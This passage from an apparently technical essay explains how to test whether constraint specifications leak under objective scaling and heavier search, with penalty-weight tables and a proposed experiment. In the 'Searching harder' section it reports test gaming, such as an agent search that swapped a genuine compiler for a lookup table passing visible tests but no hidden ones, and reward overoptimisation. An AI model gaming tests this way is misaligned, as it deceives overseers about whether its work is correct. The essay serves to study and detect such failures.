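The specification passes at the original scale and leaks as soon as k exceeds 1.25, as the ratio of weight to multiplier predicted.

Multiplying the whole objective doesn't change the hard version's solution, which is x = 1 at every scale, so any change in the soft solution must come from the penalty. Raising a single cost, such as fuel, is more realistic but can also change which permitted plan is best.

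The test should multiply the objective in the code by k, not the input data, because prices may also appear in a budget constraint. The multiplication must also leave out the penalty terms, since scaling them along with the objective does not change which solution is best. If the objective and penalties are hard to separate, dividing the penalty weights by k has the same effect.

### Searching harder

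If a solver has proved that its answer is the best, further search can't change the result. Otherwise, the tester can run more searches from different starting points or let each search run longer, but these options aren't interchangeable. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search strategies driven by language models over a full grid of numbers of starting points and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

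Several recent experiments have increased the search effort spent on optimising one measure and checked the result with another. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests covered single features, and the hidden tests combined those features. The difference between the two pass rates didn't disappear with more search, and the most severe cases often got worse. In one run, the agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later selected a lookup table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

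Adding visible tests that combined features cut the difference from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. A stronger visible test suite therefore can't replace a separate hidden one. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a small difference doesn't prove a program correct, because the hidden tests are finite too.

*Janus* (2026) describes a search for brighter fluorescent proteins, guided by a scoring model trained on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

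A search does more damage when its score tracks the real outcome poorly. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared ways of choosing data transformations for training image classifiers, using results after one round of training to predict those after twenty. On one dataset, the early and late results were strongly correlated and ranked the methods almost identically. On another, the correlation was close to zero, and brute-force search had the highest average score after one round but the lowest after twenty. The paper recommends a control that picks candidates at random, to separate the effect of selection from that of the candidates themselves. The same control would show whether a solver's candidates generally break a requirement or only the winning ones do.

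Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of answers searched and the quality of the score. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one, whose scores stood in for people's true preferences. For each prompt, they sampled up to 8,192 answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The best true score this could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%, and searching beyond what the data support risks lowering the true score.

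The plot needs separate lines for violation and quality because both can rise together. For example, Beigi and colleagues found that training increased both gaming and the share of hidden tests passed.

### Recognising the cause

Varying the penalty weight separates causes that look identical in a single test. The next table compares four specifications of the requirement x ≤ 1. The first uses a quadratic penalty, and the other three use an absolute-value penalty. The third has an unfaithful formula, which limits x to 1.5, and the fourth counts no violation until x exceeds 1.01.

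| Weight | Quadratic penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Unfaithful formula | Loose check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

At a weight of 2, all four return x = 2. Only the larger weights tell them apart:

| Cause | True violation as the weight rises | What the pattern can't rule out | Remedy |
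|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | Shrinks gradually but never reaches zero | A missing multiplier, or a penalty averaged over many points | Penalise the violation itself, or use a hard constraint |
| Underpriced absolute-value penalty | Reaches zero at a threshold and stays there | Leaks at a larger scale, on other data or with a better solver | Set the weight well above the threshold, or use a hard constraint or lexicographic order |
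| Unfaithful formula | Levels off above zero | Conflicting requirements, or a search stuck in a local minimum | Rewrite the formula |
| Loose check | Levels off at about the tolerance | A formula with a small error | Tighten the check, or repair the plan afterwards |

A formula that misstates the constraint and a check that is too loose produce the same pattern of violations, so the tester should also make the tolerance ten times smaller. If the violation shrinks too, the loose check is the cause. The violation will shrink by less than a factor of ten if the tolerance applies to its square or to an average.

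A violation that stays at zero is the hardest result to interpret. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score with a constant error still ranks every answer correctly, so more search does no systematic harm. Other errors stay hidden only because exploiting them doesn't improve the score on the test data. For example, the delivery model that lacked its van limit would pass at every scale on a day with 60 parcels, because multiplying the costs doesn't fill the vans.

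### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a language model to write the same requirements as hard, weighted and lexicographic specifications and then solved all three under increasing pressure. Goel and colleagues came closest. They had models write both weighted and lexicographic formulations, but solved each problem at only one set of costs.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) covers part of the question. It compares weighted and lexicographic versions of a path-planning problem, both written by researchers. With a single weight of 0.05, the planner reached its goal in all 20 runs but crossed a forbidden zone every time. Separate weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 protected the more important constraint in the run shown, but that ratio has to be tuned for each environment. The lexicographic method takes the order of priority directly.

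*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) compares ways of giving a language model the requirements for a home. When the requirements were only in the prompt, 1.76% of the model's recommendations broke at least one, compared with an expected 66.6% for random choices. When a filter first removed the homes that didn't meet the requirements, none of the recommendations could break one.

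The full experiment could run as follows:

1. Take standard problems, such as delivery and rostering, and add a requirement to each. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that adding even simple constraints lowered models' accuracy substantially, while more complex wording had little effect.
2. Have people write a checker for each requirement and choose data on which the requirement binds.
3. Ask one model for a hard, a weighted and a lexicographic version, several times each.
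4. Solve every version with the objective multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and with several search budgets at each scale.
5. Record the true violation, the cost of the plan and whether a plan exists.

The weighted versions should run again with weights known to be large enough, to show whether a leak comes from the weights or the formulas. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a weight larger than all the soft penalties combined is enough when there are finitely many options and at least one meets every hard condition. Here the weight would also have to cover the largest saving in the scaled objective that a violation could bring.

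With an exact solver, theory predicts these results:

| Version | Effect of multiplying the objective |
|---|---|
| Hard | None. A faithful formula never leaks, and an unfaithful one leaks equally at every scale |
| Weighted | More specifications leak, each starting where its weight falls below the threshold |
| Lexicographic | None, beyond the solver's tolerance |

If violations in a supposedly hard version grow with the scale, its code must contain a penalty. If the weighted versions leak no more than the hard ones even at 16 times the original scale, the model's weights are large enough for most purposes. If the hard versions already leak almost as often as the weighted ones, faulty formulas matter more than weights. Finding no leaks in 100 independent specifications of each kind would still be consistent with a true leak rate of about 3%.

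A smaller version of the test needs no new output from a language model, because Goel and colleagues have released the raw outputs of every run they report. In their trip problems, cost only breaks ties between plans that meet the preferences equally well, so multiplying the cost does not change the correct plan. Someone could multiply the cost term in each stored program, solve the program again and count how many more preferences the resulting plans fail to meet.
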